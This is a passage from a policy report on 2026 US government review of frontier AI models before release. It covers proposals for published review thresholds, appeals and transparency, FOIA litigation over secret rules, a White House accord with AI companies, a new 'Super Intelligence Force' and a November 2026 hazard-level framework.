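De Mooy argues along similar lines in Tech Policy Press. She accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle, and that some of the technical detail should be secret. Export rules for encryption, she points out, long relied on published thresholds, such as the length of a key in bits, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified. She wants a developer, a customer or a member of Congress to be able to answer five questions:

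- **What makes a model covered?** Officials should publish the kinds of ability that count and the standard of evidence, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will need a review.
- **How long can a review last?** The company should be free to release the model when time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific law and explains why. The delay to GPT-5.6 showed that nobody had defined when the clock starts or what justifies an extension.
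- **Who gets early access?** About 100 organizations had it in August, under no published criteria.
- **How can a developer appeal?** It should get a written explanation, with only narrow deletions for national security, and a hearing before a different authority.
- **What will the public learn?** The government should at least publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

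The first question is the hardest to answer in public. A threshold based on computing power is easy to publish, and an earlier federal rule used 10²⁶ operations. But De Mooy warns that developers can stay under such a limit, and that later training that uses little computing power can change what a model can do. A threshold based on specific hacking abilities would be more accurate, but defining it precisely might reveal what the NSA fears most. She proposes a public threshold that only triggers a review, with secret tests that determine the result. Answering the other four questions would reveal almost nothing about the tests.

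Conner worried more about favouritism. Under secret rules, he wrote, a president could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He gave no evidence that either had happened. Published criteria would make such abuse easier to detect, and he thought the administration's record of punishing its critics gave good reason to worry. He also acknowledged that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

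In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal website Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI institute tests American companies' models. If the framework forbade sharing during the review, British testers would have to wait or rely on the US government's account of the results.

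The public has also lost a source of information about models. De Mooy cites a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of them. Hickok had pointed out in June that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the rules, as Allen (2026) announced on 2 September in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal may not be final, because the act lets agencies withhold only properly classified records, and a judge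 can check whether officials classified them properly.

### The accord, the Force and a public alternative

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House accord, and this time he posted the text on social media. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their AI from breaking into other people's systems. The reported terms contain nothing about classifying weights or research. Auditors would bring more outsiders into the companies, though WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that Trump called the arrangement "self-policing".

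On 4 October Trump named the leaders of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he now calls "super intelligence". Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton has pointed to financial regulators as examples to follow, though an intelligence chief might seem likely to favour secrecy. The outside participants include David Sacks, who had warned against a fusion of companies and government.

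According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's charter directs it to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a requirement would be a compulsory security rule, the third step on the scale. Companies would have to share some of their secrets with officials, but the rule would not determine whether the public also learns of the incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 16 October the Force had told laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". If the 120 days began in mid-October, the Force's recommendations are due in mid-February 2027.

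*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy document from November 2026, takes inspection and published safety levels from the nuclear precedent, whereas most of the proposals since 2023 took secrecy. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and American health officials do something similar for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under the November plan, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies, among others, would set similar hazard levels for AI. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would have its own safeguards.

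Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal examiners do at large banks and nuclear power plants, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. This proposal is again at the third step on the scale. The hazard levels would be public within six months. Some of the tests behind them would have to stay secret, but a developer could look up which safeguards its model needed without asking the NSA.
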